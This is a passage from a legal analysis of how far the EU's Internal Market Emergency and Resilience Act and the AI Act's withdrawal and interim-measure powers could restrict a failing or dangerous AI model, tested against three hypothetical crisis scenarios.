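Part of IMERA applies all the time. Every member state must have a central liaison office, which alerts the Commission and the other states to significant incidents, meaning those that significantly disrupt or could significantly disrupt the internal market and its supply chains. The office has to consider how many companies an incident affects, how long it will last, how much of the market it covers and what it does to goods that have no substitute. The failures in the damage case would probably justify an alert within the first two days. The evaluators' report in the warning case might not, because a finding about a model is not obviously an "incident".

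The Commission also trains the staff of these offices and encourages companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols, which set out what each company will do once emergency mode begins. Cloud companies and hospitals could use a protocol to agree who gets spare server capacity if a major AI model becomes unavailable. The Commission must run a stress test at least once every two years, based on a scenario for a specific sector, but the final text does not require companies to take part. Agence Europe's *Disappointed but determined MEPs call for further work on emergency instrument* quotes a German member of Parliament who regretted that the stress tests would be voluntary and that Parliament had not achieved its aims on strategic reserves.

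### Vigilance mode and emergency mode

The Council can activate two further levels, vigilance mode and emergency mode. It can use emergency mode without using vigilance mode first, or use both at the same time.

| | Vigilance mode | Emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The threat of a crisis that could escalate into an internal market emergency within six months | A crisis that severely disrupts free movement, or severely disrupts supply chains and has led or is likely to lead to divergent national measures |
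| Main criteria | Time left before escalation; companies, critical goods and services, and areas likely to suffer | Obstacles to free movement that affect at least one vital sector; for supply chains, also the availability of substitutes |
| List of goods and services | Those "of critical importance" | Those that are "crisis-relevant", where applicable |
| Maximum duration | Six months, renewable | Six months, renewable |
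| Main effect | National authorities monitor supply chains | Limits on national restrictions; requests to companies |

The procedure is almost the same for both modes. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, which has one member from each state and one from the Commission, advises on whether the situation meets the criteria. The Commission considers this advice and decides whether to propose activation. The Council can then activate the mode through an implementing act, adopted by qualified majority. The Commission originally proposed to activate vigilance mode itself, but the legislators gave that decision to the Council.

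The Commission chairs the Board, which meets at least three times a year and includes a permanent observer from Parliament. In an AI crisis, governments could send a specialist along with their usual representative, and the chair could invite independent evaluators or the AI provider, though neither would have a vote. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the Board's opinions but is free to disagree. Even if all 27 governments thought an AI failure met the criteria, the Council could not activate emergency mode without a Commission proposal.

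For vigilance mode, the Council must assess the potential impact on free movement and supply chains, list the goods and services concerned, and justify the monitoring as necessary and proportionate. It does not need to show that any harm has occurred. For emergency mode, the Commission and the Council need "concrete and reliable evidence" and must consider nine indicators, including the number of incident alerts, the number of users who rely on the disrupted sector, and whether other EU crisis mechanisms are already active. Another indicator is whether the affected companies have failed to solve the problem voluntarily within a reasonable time, so in the damage case the provider's failed repair would count in favour of activation.

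The Council can extend either mode by up to six months at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. The Commission should normally propose an extension at least 30 days before the mode expires. If it finds that the emergency is over, it must propose deactivation without delay. The Board can prompt it to do so by issuing an opinion. The Commission then has four months to evaluate the measures and report to Parliament and the Council.

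### The missing definition of an emergency

The Act defines "crisis" and "internal market emergency mode" but not "internal market emergency", although the test for vigilance mode depends on that term. Guido Bellenghi, another scholar of EU emergency law, thinks the definition of emergency mode also provides the definition of "internal market emergency". Moberg disagrees and derives the term's meaning from several of the Act's articles. He finds three grades of crisis: an ordinary one that activates neither mode, one that could escalate and justifies vigilance mode, and one serious enough for emergency mode.

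The Act's adjectives don't clearly separate an ordinary crisis from one that justifies emergency mode. An ordinary crisis requires a "severe" negative impact on the functioning of the market, while emergency mode requires a "significant" one on the market itself. Moberg takes "significant" to be the higher grade, but in everyday English it sounds milder, if anything. The requirement that the disruption itself be severe is more useful, because a government can at least use figures to argue about it.

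"Divergent national measures" are probably the most important words for AI in the definition of emergency mode. A severe supply chain disruption can trigger emergency mode only if member states have reacted to it in different ways or are likely to. Moberg considers this condition excessive and largely moot, because he can hardly imagine a major disruption to which governments would not respond.

Moberg also argues that governments cause the typical internal market emergency by trying to protect their own populations. He has trouble finding counterexamples. When the eruption of an Icelandic volcano made flying dangerous across Europe in 2010, air traffic restrictions kept planes on the ground. His best counterexample is the *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021. A large AI failure might be a better one than either, since it could stop services in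 many countries within hours, before any government had reacted. Moberg accepts that IMERA should also cover emergencies that governments don't cause, because several of its measures would be useful in them.

A law modelled on the pandemic might not work well in such a case. Réka Somssich, in *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* (2025), finds that the law tries to deal with all the problems the internal market had during COVID-19, but questions whether it is flexible enough for different crises. AI is a good reason to share her doubt. Europe faced mask shortages and border closures in 2020, whereas the problem in the damage and warning cases is a service that is available everywhere and may be dangerous.

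### Use so far

The Council does not appear to have activated either mode yet, and there is no sign of a stress test or simulation based on an AI scenario. Agence Europe reported that the Board planned to use its first formal meeting, on 4 June 2026, to discuss the effects of events in the Middle East on supply chains. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Update on the Internal Market and Emergency Resilience Act (IMERA)* (2026), the Commission was due to present the Act's implementation and next steps to Council working parties on 1 July.

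This short record is little evidence of how readily the Council would act. *Safeguarding Supply Chains with Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2026), by the Irish business lobby Ibec, cites the energy crisis caused by the war between the United States, Israel and Iran as a reminder of how abruptly the market can be disrupted. But IMERA does not cover energy products, so the Council may have left it unused for reasons other than the severity of the crisis.

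IMERA began to apply on 29 May 2026. If the two-year interval for stress tests runs from that date, the first test is due by May 2028. An AI scenario would be an obvious choice, given the confusion in RAND's exercises.

### What the exclusions remove from an AI crisis

Article 2 excludes certain goods and services from IMERA. The exclusions do not cover AI models or cloud services, but they do cover many things that an AI failure could damage.

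| Excluded | Effect in an AI crisis | What probably remains covered |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | The Council cannot list AI chips as crisis-relevant | Cloud services, and perhaps complete servers |
| Energy products and electricity | A power shortage does not itself count | Effects of a blackout on transport and factories |
| Financial services | Failed payments do not themselves count | An AI service that banks happen to use |
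| Medicines, medical devices and certain other medical supplies | Shortages belong under EU health law | Hospital services and ordinary office software |
| Defence products | Military AI systems are outside the law | Civilian models that armed forces also use |

The legislators excluded medical goods to avoid duplicating the EU's health security rules, but IMERA's rules against unjustified national restrictions on free movement still apply to these goods in emergency mode. The exclusion could also affect AI directly, because software that helps doctors make a diagnosis can count as a medical device. An agent that schedules operations usually would not, so IMERA could cover some of a hospital's AI tools but not others. IMERA also leaves national security to the member states.

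The reach of the exclusions is uncertain. On a strict reading, the Council would have to ignore all harm to banks when deciding whether a crisis exists. A more natural reading is that IMERA cannot regulate banking or secure its supply, but that banks still count as users of other services. The indicators for emergency mode support this reading, since they refer to the users who rely on the disrupted sector, whoever they are. If an AI provider stopped serving Europe, the disrupted service would be AI, and a bank would be one of its customers. This argument is harder to make if the AI service keeps running but payments fail, because the disrupted service is then payments.

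### The definition applied to the three cases

IMERA excludes the strongest evidence in the damage case. The failed card payments were the main support for the argument under Article 122, but they are a financial service that IMERA excludes. That leaves the hospitals, whose agents also order medicines, but medicines are excluded too. The remaining harm is a serious failure of health care in six countries that has little to do with trade between them. After two days, the Commission would have difficulty showing an obstacle to free movement.

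The governments' reactions could change that. Suppose that one member state bans the model completely, a second bans it only in hospitals and a third allows it under human supervision. A company that has built the model into its software can no longer sell the same version in all three countries. If enough companies had this problem, the Commission could argue that the national bans severely disrupt the free movement of services. Restrictions on AI would then have helped to create the internal market emergency. The EU would use IMERA to keep those restrictions compatible with the free movement of services, which would do little to help the Commission if it wanted the model switched off everywhere.

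The list of crisis-relevant goods and services presents a similar problem, because it is for things essential to responding to a crisis. The Council might list replacement software or technical support for hospitals, but it could hardly list the malfunctioning model.

In the warning case, emergency mode is unavailable because nothing has disrupted the market. Vigilance mode fits better because it covers threats and requires only that a crisis could escalate into an emergency within six months. Someone who already has access to the model could attack a power grid within that time, but the evaluators cannot say whether anyone will, and the Council must consider how long the threat is likely to take to escalate. Opponents would also point out that the feared harm is a loss of electricity, which IMERA excludes. The Commission would have to rely on the consequences for other sectors, such as stopped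 trains and factories that cannot deliver. It could reasonably do so, because the legislators had large-scale cyber attacks in mind, and few of those would be worse than one on the grid. Vigilance mode is thus possible in a case that would probably fail under Article 122, but it would only lead to monitoring and leave the model on the market.

The dependence case comes closest to the crisis the legislators had in mind. A foreign supplier suddenly stops deliveries, and customers in many countries lose a service they use every day. The Act's exclusions would have little effect here, because the missing service is AI itself. Free movement mainly concerns trade between member states, so an American company's withdrawal would be better described as a broken supply chain than as an obstacle to free movement.

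Much would then depend on whether customers could find substitutes, which the Commission and the Council must assess whenever supply chains break down. The rivals' limited capacity would support the Commission's case, because a shortage of substitutes is one of the nine indicators. Its evidence would have to cover available server capacity as well as the number of competing models, since rivals without spare capacity may be unable to take new customers immediately.

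The shortage could also lead to the kind of national measures that prompted the law. A government with large data centres on its territory might order them to serve domestic hospitals first, much as governments kept medical supplies at home in 2020. Hospitals in smaller member states would then lose access to capacity in a neighbouring country.

On a strict reading of the Act, the Council would still have to wait until at least one government had started to hoard capacity before activating emergency mode. The definition of emergency mode covers supply chain disruptions that are merely "likely" to lead to divergent national measures, but the activation criteria in Article 17 require the Commission and the Council to assess whether the crisis "creates" an obstacle to free movement. It would be safer to activate vigilance mode on the first day and have emergency mode ready. If the rivals added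 capacity quickly and no government interfered, the shortage might be over before the Council needed to activate emergency mode.

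## Information requests and priority requests under the Act

Once emergency mode is on, the Commission can ask companies for information, ask them to prioritise certain orders, and speed up the approval of certain products. It can also make recommendations to governments and buy goods and services on their behalf. Moberg calls these powers "quite far-reaching" and quotes Somssich to similar effect, but companies can decline almost everything the Commission asks of them. The purpose of the measures is an even bigger obstacle to using them to restrict AI, because the legislators wanted to relieve shortages and an order to switch off a model would take a service away.

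### The two-tier rule

Under Article 26, the Commission may use information requests, faster product approvals or priority-rated requests only after the Council has activated emergency mode and adopted a list of crisis-relevant goods or services. The Commission must specify which listed items each measure covers. According to the preamble, it should also give companies a reasonable time to solve the problem voluntarily. The measures end when emergency mode ends.

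The Council can activate emergency mode without adopting a list, for instance if it only wants to stop governments from blocking trade with each other. Without a list, the Commission could not even send companies a formal questionnaire.

National governments can object again after the Council's vote, because the Commission has to submit its draft measure to a committee of their representatives, who can reject it by qualified majority. In urgent cases the Commission can adopt an information request or activate the product procedures before consulting the committee, but IMERA does not allow this for priority-rated requests.

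Vigilance mode does not satisfy Article 26. In the warning case, vigilance mode is the most the Council could plausibly activate. National authorities could then ask companies about their supply chains, but the companies would not have to answer.

### Information requests

Suppose the Council has activated emergency mode in the dependence case and listed servers and cloud computing as crisis-relevant. The Commission wants to know how soon rival providers could start serving the hospitals and tax offices that have lost their AI model.

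Article 27 allows the Commission to request information only if there is a severe shortage or an imminent threat of one. The Commission must need the information to judge whether a measure such as joint purchasing would help, and it must have failed to get the information from national authorities or other sources. It must also consult the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board.

The Commission first asks companies to provide information voluntarily by a deadline. If they do not reply, or do not tell it enough, it can adopt an implementing act setting out which companies it will ask, what it wants to know and why. It then sends each company an individual decision. The company must either provide the information or explain why it cannot, within at most 20 working days. It may ask for one extension, and it can challenge the decision before the EU courts.

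Twenty working days is about four weeks, and the voluntary request and the committee take additional time. The Commission can set a shorter deadline, but it has to consider the company's size and the effort involved. If it allowed the full period in the dependence case, many customers might have moved to rivals before those rivals had to report how much spare capacity they had.

A company may refuse an information request if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. The preamble adds other reasons, such as the risk of breaking a confidentiality agreement under non-EU law or revealing information about national security. An American cloud company whose contracts are subject to Californian law could often cite the risk of breaking a confidentiality agreement. The Commission may not disclose the refusal or the reasons for it, so it cannot pressure the company through publicity.

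Companies face no penalty for refusing a request. The Act's only fines are for breaking a priority-rated request that a company has accepted. When the Council of the EU announced the political agreement on the Act, it stressed that companies would have to explain any refusal. A company that neither answered nor explained itself would be ignoring a binding decision, but the Commission could not fine it under the Act.

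The Commission can ask about only three subjects:

- production capacity and stocks of listed goods, including at plants outside the EU that the company operates, contracts with or buys from;
- the planned output of those goods over the next three months, if a schedule exists;
- disruptions and shortages in the supply chains of listed goods or services.

The first two items cover only goods. The Commission could ask a manufacturer how many servers it has in stock, but its questions to the provider of a hosted AI model would have to concern disruptions and shortages. For example, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the provider is short of computing capacity and when the provider expects to have more.

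Model weights and safety test results fall outside all three items. Incident logs are a slightly harder case because they record a kind of disruption. In the damage case, the Commission might argue that it needs to know the cause of the fault to estimate how long hospitals will be without working software. That would justify asking for an expected repair date, but hardly for a full record of what the agents did. The Commission would also have to show that the information was strictly necessary to choose a measure against the shortage, but it could decide to buy replacement software without knowing why the old software failed.

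A further obstacle in the damage case is that the Commission can send a request only to companies able to produce or distribute listed goods or services, or components of listed goods. The Council would be very unlikely to list the malfunctioning model, so the Commission might not be allowed to send a request to the provider with the most relevant information.

The Commission would have to use its separate information powers under the AI Act. A provider might object by citing recital 77 of IMERA, which gives IMERA's information rules priority during emergency mode, but only for requests with the same purpose. Investigating whether a model is safe has a different purpose from surveying scarce supplies.

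### Priority-rated requests

In a priority-rated request, the Commission asks a company to produce or supply certain goods before it fulfils its other orders. The Commission can do this only in exceptional situations, when there is a severe and persistent shortage of a listed good and IMERA's other measures could not provide it. The Commission must first consult the member states where the companies are established and take "utmost account" of their views.

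The published text of Article 29 covers only goods, although the Council referred to requests for "critical goods or services" when it announced the political agreement. In the dependence case, the Commission therefore could not use a priority-rated request to ask the departing provider to keep its model running, or to ask a rival to serve hospitals first. It could ask a European manufacturer to build servers for a hospital's cloud supplier, if the exclusion of semiconductors does not cover complete servers. The shortage would also have to be persistent, which is doubtful if customers can switch models within weeks.

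The Commission must state in a priority request that the company is free to refuse. According to the preamble, the company need not give reasons or even send an explicit refusal. If it accepts, the Commission adopts an implementing act that fixes the quantity, the deadline and the beneficiaries. The price must be fair and take account of what the company gives up by postponing other work.

An accepted priority request takes precedence over the company's existing obligations concerning the same goods. If a bank's servers arrive late because a hospital gets them first, the manufacturer is not liable to the bank for the delay. This protection applies only to contracts governed by the law of a member state. A manufacturer that has promised servers to a customer under New York law could still face a claim, which gives it a good reason to refuse the request.

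A company that accepts a priority request and then fails to fulfil it, intentionally or through gross negligence, risks a fine of up to €100,000, or €25,000 if it is a small or medium-sized company. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. For a large manufacturer, the fine would matter less than losing its protection against claims from customers whose orders it delayed.

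### What the Commission originally proposed

In 2022 the Commission proposed much stronger powers than Parliament and the Council adopted two years later. The table compares the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, with the adopted law.

| Subject | Proposal, 2022 | Adopted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lists crisis-relevant goods and services | Commission | Council |
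| Scope of information requests | Capacity, stocks, output, disruptions and other information needed to assess a shortage | Capacity, stocks, output and disruptions only |
| Failure to answer a binding information request | Fine of up to €200,000 | No fine |
| Refusal to prioritise an order | Company must give reasons within 10 days | Company need not give reasons |
| Failure to carry out an accepted order | Fine of up to 1% of average daily turnover for each working day | Fine of up to €100,000 in total |
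| Strategic reserves | Commission can set targets and, exceptionally, order a member state to build up stocks | No provision |
| Unlawful national restrictions | Commission can order a government to abolish them | No such power |

A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million. Under the proposal, it could have been fined €1 million for each working day it broke an accepted order, up to €365 million. Under the Act, it risks a fine of €100,000.

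*How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* says the most problematic provisions of the proposal are those that let the Commission instruct companies to prioritise orders without their consent. This slightly overstates the power the Commission asked for. The Commission could have required a company either to accept a priority order or to explain its refusal, and a lack of capacity or serious economic hardship would have been acceptable reasons. A company could have been fined for giving no explanation, but not for giving a poor one. The Commission could, however, have published the company's reasons, and few companies would have wanted to defend a refusal in public during a crisis.

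Member states considered the priority orders and strategic reserves "too intrusive and disproportionate", according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note on its negotiating position. The Council changed the text to reflect an opinion its lawyers had issued that April on the proposal's legal basis and proportionality. It tied the definitions more closely to Article 114 and let companies explain why they had not provided information instead of providing it, though they could still be fined under that version.

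The Commission's evidence was not very strong either. Ragonnaud (2024) reports in *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA)* that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion in July 2022 and approved a revised version with reservations in August. Some governments complained that the assessment did not show how the law would work in practice.

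All but two member states backed the Council's narrower text on 7 June 2023, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its mandate for single market emergency instrument*. The Council had deleted priority orders from it. The deal with Parliament in February 2024 restored them as requests that companies can refuse.

Even the 2022 proposal would not have let the Commission suspend an AI model. Its broader wording on information might have helped investigators a little, but only to assess a shortage. The proposal could even have worked against an AI restriction, because if a government had banned a model during emergency mode, the Commission could have ordered it to lift the ban after finding it clearly unlawful. The Council removed this power to avoid interfering with the Commission's existing powers over national rules.

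This history makes it hard to read a power to stop services into the final text. Governments objected to compulsory priority orders, and legislators removed the fine for ignoring an information request. They are unlikely to have given the Commission power over a company's whole business without saying so in the text. Moberg also asks whether measures such as information requests and joint purchasing are necessary for the functioning of the internal market, as an Article 114 measure must be. A power to shut down a service would need a much clearer justification.

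### The stronger powers of the Chips Act

The EU Chips Act of 2023, which covers the semiconductors that IMERA excludes, lets the Commission compel certain chip factories to accept an order and put it ahead of others. The Council must first activate a crisis stage, on a proposal from the Commission, when a serious shortage of chips threatens critical sectors such as health or energy.

The duty applies to factories with a special status under the Act and to companies that agreed to it in return for public support. They can ask for a review if they lack the capacity or if the order would cause them particular hardship, but they cannot simply decline. A company that disobeys risks penalty payments linked to its daily turnover. The Commission can also fine companies that do not answer its information requests.

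This makes the Chips Act a better instrument than IMERA for redirecting scarce hardware. If a European factory had to make chips for medical equipment first, an AI company that had ordered from the same factory would have to wait. The effect on AI would still be small, because manufacturers in Asia, above all in Taiwan, produce most of the leading AI chips. An order to a European factory also would not affect chips already running in data centres. Like IMERA, the Chips Act lets the Commission move a customer up the queue, but it does not let the Commission forbid a factory from supplying an AI company.

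The Chips Act's crisis powers are stronger than IMERA's partly because chip manufacturers accept them in return for special status or public money. These manufacturers know the conditions when they apply, whereas IMERA could affect almost any company that makes something useful in a crisis. If the EU wanted a claim on computing capacity in an emergency, it could attach a similar condition to subsidies for data centres. The Commission has announced a revision of the Chips Act, which may change its crisis powers.

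### Faster product approvals

During the pandemic, Europe needed protective equipment faster than the ordinary process could approve it. IMERA therefore came with two companion laws, Regulation 2024/2748 and Directive 2024/2749, which add emergency procedures to 16 existing product laws. The Commission can activate these procedures for listed goods in short supply while emergency mode lasts.

The bodies that test products must then deal with crisis-relevant goods first. If testing takes too long, a national authority can allow a product on its own market without the usual assessment, as long as the product meets the safety requirements. The Commission can extend that permission to the whole EU. Manufacturers can also follow suitable national or international standards instead of the usual European ones, and the Commission can issue technical specifications.

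The 16 acts cover products such as lifts, machinery, protective equipment and radio equipment. The AI Act is not among them, so a company offering a replacement AI system could not use these procedures to avoid the AI Act's requirements. The procedures could help with hardware, since the list includes the rules on low-voltage electrical equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which apply to servers. But manufacturers can usually assess such equipment themselves, without an outside body, so the procedures might not save much time.

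These procedures would not help the Commission restrict AI, because they let it relax the rules on selling a product but not tighten them. An authority could refuse emergency permission for a new server, but the manufacturer could still sell it after completing the ordinary assessment.

### Why none of these powers can stop a supplier

Every measure in this part of IMERA is meant to increase supplies or send them where people need them most. The Commission can use information requests to find out where there is capacity and priority-rated requests to change the order of deliveries, and the product procedures bring goods to market sooner. The Commission can also recommend that governments share scarce supplies, expand production or speed up permits. None of these provisions lets it order a company to stop supplying anything.

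The Act does not provide for suspending a service, even when a suspension would serve one of its aims. If the Council had listed hospital services as crisis-relevant, for example, making them available again would be one of those aims. Someone favouring a broader reading could then argue, as for Article 122 in the damage case, that switching off the agents restores the services they disrupt, but the aim would not itself create a power to switch them off.

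Article 35 is the most promising provision for this argument. If a member state reports a shortage of a listed service, the Commission may recommend measures that reorganise supply chains and increase the service's availability. The Act's list of example measures is not exhaustive, so the Commission could try to present disconnecting faulty agents as a reorganisation of how hospitals get their software. The wording about supply chains, production lines and existing stocks does not fit this well, but recommendations are not binding, so few governments would bother to challenge one. A recommendation might help get hospitals in six countries to act on the same day, but each government would still need its own legal power to compel an unwilling hospital.

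A provider could also promise in a voluntary crisis protocol to disconnect its agents from hospitals if the agents malfunctioned. That might be the quickest solution, but it would depend on the provider joining the protocol and keeping its promise.

### Restricting AI by diverting computing capacity

The best argument that IMERA can restrict AI is that the Commission could do so indirectly, by reserving computing capacity for a crisis. AI models need this capacity, so if the Commission secured enough of it for hospitals, other users such as advertising agencies and software firms would have to use less AI, even if no one ordered them to.

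Priority-rated requests offer little support for this idea, because cloud computing is a service. The Commission could ask for new servers to go to hospitals first, which would slow other customers' expansion but leave their existing AI services running. It could also recommend under Article 34 that member states with spare cloud capacity share it with those that have too little, but this would not give governments any power over private data centres.

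Joint purchasing is the most realistic route. The Commission and the member states can buy listed services together, and the states may rent or lease the capacity they obtain. Two or more member states can also ask the Commission to buy on their behalf. In extreme urgency, the Commission and the contractor can agree to increase such a contract to up to double its original value. These powers are also available in vigilance mode, so the EU could start buying before the shortage became an emergency.

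Suppose a rival provider in the dependence case has 100 units of capacity, its customers use 90, and the hospitals need 20. The Commission can lease the 10 free units without affecting anyone. To supply the other 10, the provider would have to reduce its service to existing customers. It might agree for a high enough price, but those customers could claim damages if it broke their contracts, because IMERA's protection from liability covers only accepted priority-rated requests for goods. The provider would probably offer the free units and wait for new servers.

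The reply is therefore partly right, because a large public purchase could leave other customers with less AI, at least for a few weeks. But the provider would decide whether to sell, and the Commission could not choose which uses of AI would be cut back. Those customers could also switch to another provider with spare capacity.

This route is even less useful in the damage and warning cases, where the danger comes from a particular model. Leasing capacity for hospitals would not remove that model from the servers it already runs on, and its provider would have no reason to rent out machines it needs for its own customers. The Commission also could not lease servers just to keep them idle, because the purchasing rules are for obtaining goods and services that people need in the crisis. The Court of Justice can annul an act if an institution used a power for a purpose other than its intended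 one.

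## EU powers made for taking products and AI models off the market

IMERA does not let the Commission stop a company from supplying something, but several ordinary EU laws do. The most important here is the AI Act, which lets the Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its AI model. Older laws contain emergency powers over dangerous consumer goods and food, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has a crisis mechanism. Article 122 remains relevant for measures against a dangerous model that these laws do not allow.

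The AI Act treats models differently from systems, which are finished products that run on a model, such as a chatbot or an agent that schedules operations. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, partly to change this division. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they did not change the articles on the Commission's powers over models (88 to 94 and 101) or on dangerous systems (79 to 82).

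### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The table lists the Commission's powers in the order it would normally use them, except for the interim measure, which it can use early.

| Power | Condition | What the provider has to do | Time |
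|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | Supply documents and answers | Commission sets a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Give access to the model | Commission sets a deadline |
| Measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No period in the article |
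| Interim measure (Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgency and an apparent infringement | Keep the model off the market, for example | No period in the article |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent infringement or refusal | Pay up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least 21 days to answer the findings |

The powers are strongest for models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

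Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can also act without an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it evaluates a model. The Office does not need the Board's approval.

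Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. These powers address the main weakness of IMERA's information requests, which cover stocks and shortages but not model safety.

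### When the Commission can have a model withdrawn

The Commission may "request" measures under Article 93, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101. For the company in the earlier example, with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine would be about €1.1 billion, compared with €100,000 under IMERA. The rules on models don't provide for daily penalty payments, so a company that can afford the fine could keep its model running for some time.

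The European Commission's *Article 93* is unclear about whether a provider must have broken the law before the Commission can act. It lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, provided only that this is necessary and appropriate.

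The Commission could therefore argue that it may have a dangerous model withdrawn even if the provider has breached no obligation. A provider would reply that the preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024, an unofficial edition of EU laws) presents withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing a provider's obligations. The article's wording favours the Commission, but it would be safer for the Commission to identify a breach as well. It usually could, because a provider that leaves a serious systemic risk in place has probably neglected its duty to reduce that risk.

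### Urgent interim measures

The quickest power is in the Commission's implementing regulation rather than in the AI Act itself. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures by decision when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These measures expressly include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation.

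This would work for a hosted model that is already on sale. The AI Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which a provider does every day it runs the service.

The EU's general market surveillance rules, which the AI Act extends to model providers, normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. In principle, the Commission could issue an order within a day or two of a serious failure.

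However, a provider would have a serious argument against such an order. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the AI Act that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. An implementing act cannot add powers to the law it implements, so the provider could claim that the regulation unlawfully adds one.

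The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980), a competition case. The Court held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition rules of the time did not mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The same reasoning fits Article 93 quite well. But EU legislators have since written interim measures into other laws, including the DSA, and a court could infer that their omission from the AI Act was deliberate. The Commission would reduce this risk by also making a formal request under Article 93.

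### Use of the powers so far

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. One set concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

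Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier became more explicit on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, who revealed this to journalists in Lisbon, said formal investigations were still possible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Several outlets, including Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, had reported in October that the AI Office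 was "investigating" the two companies, which overstated what had happened.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any provider to restrict or withdraw a model. More than ten weeks passed between its first requests and its follow-up questions. That pace suggests that action could be slow, but the Commission was not dealing with a continuing emergency, since the attack on Hugging Face had ended before the Commission's powers began. A lack of staff may limit the Commission more than procedure does. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in the months before August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

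### The slower route for AI systems

National authorities can act against a dangerous AI system under Article 79 of the AI Act. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market (European Commission, *Article 79*).

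The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other national authorities must also take appropriate measures. An objection starts the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81, in which the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban was justified. A ban across the EU could therefore take four to seven months from the first order, although the first country's ban would apply in the meantime. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

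Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The national authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the measure. The article applies only to "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment, border control and the operation of power grids.

Article 79 covers high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that break the transparency rules, according to the preamble on Springlex. But the 2026 amendments postponed most requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until those dates, an authority that examines a faulty hospital agent may find that the agent has broken no requirement.

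Many agents will not be high-risk even after those dates. The Act expressly excludes financial fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit checks, so an agent that looks for suspicious transactions would probably not face the strictest rules. An agent that schedules routine operations would probably not face them either.

The amendments strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained it. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including some systems provided by financial institutions and those used in critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority and can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The company in the earlier example would pay up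 to €5 million a day.

If nothing else can remove a serious risk, market surveillance authorities can require internet companies to block access to a website that offers a dangerous product. The AI Office now has the same power over AI systems. That could help against a foreign provider that ignores a withdrawal order, at least if the provider offers its model to the public through its own chatbot.

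### Emergency powers over consumer goods, food and platforms

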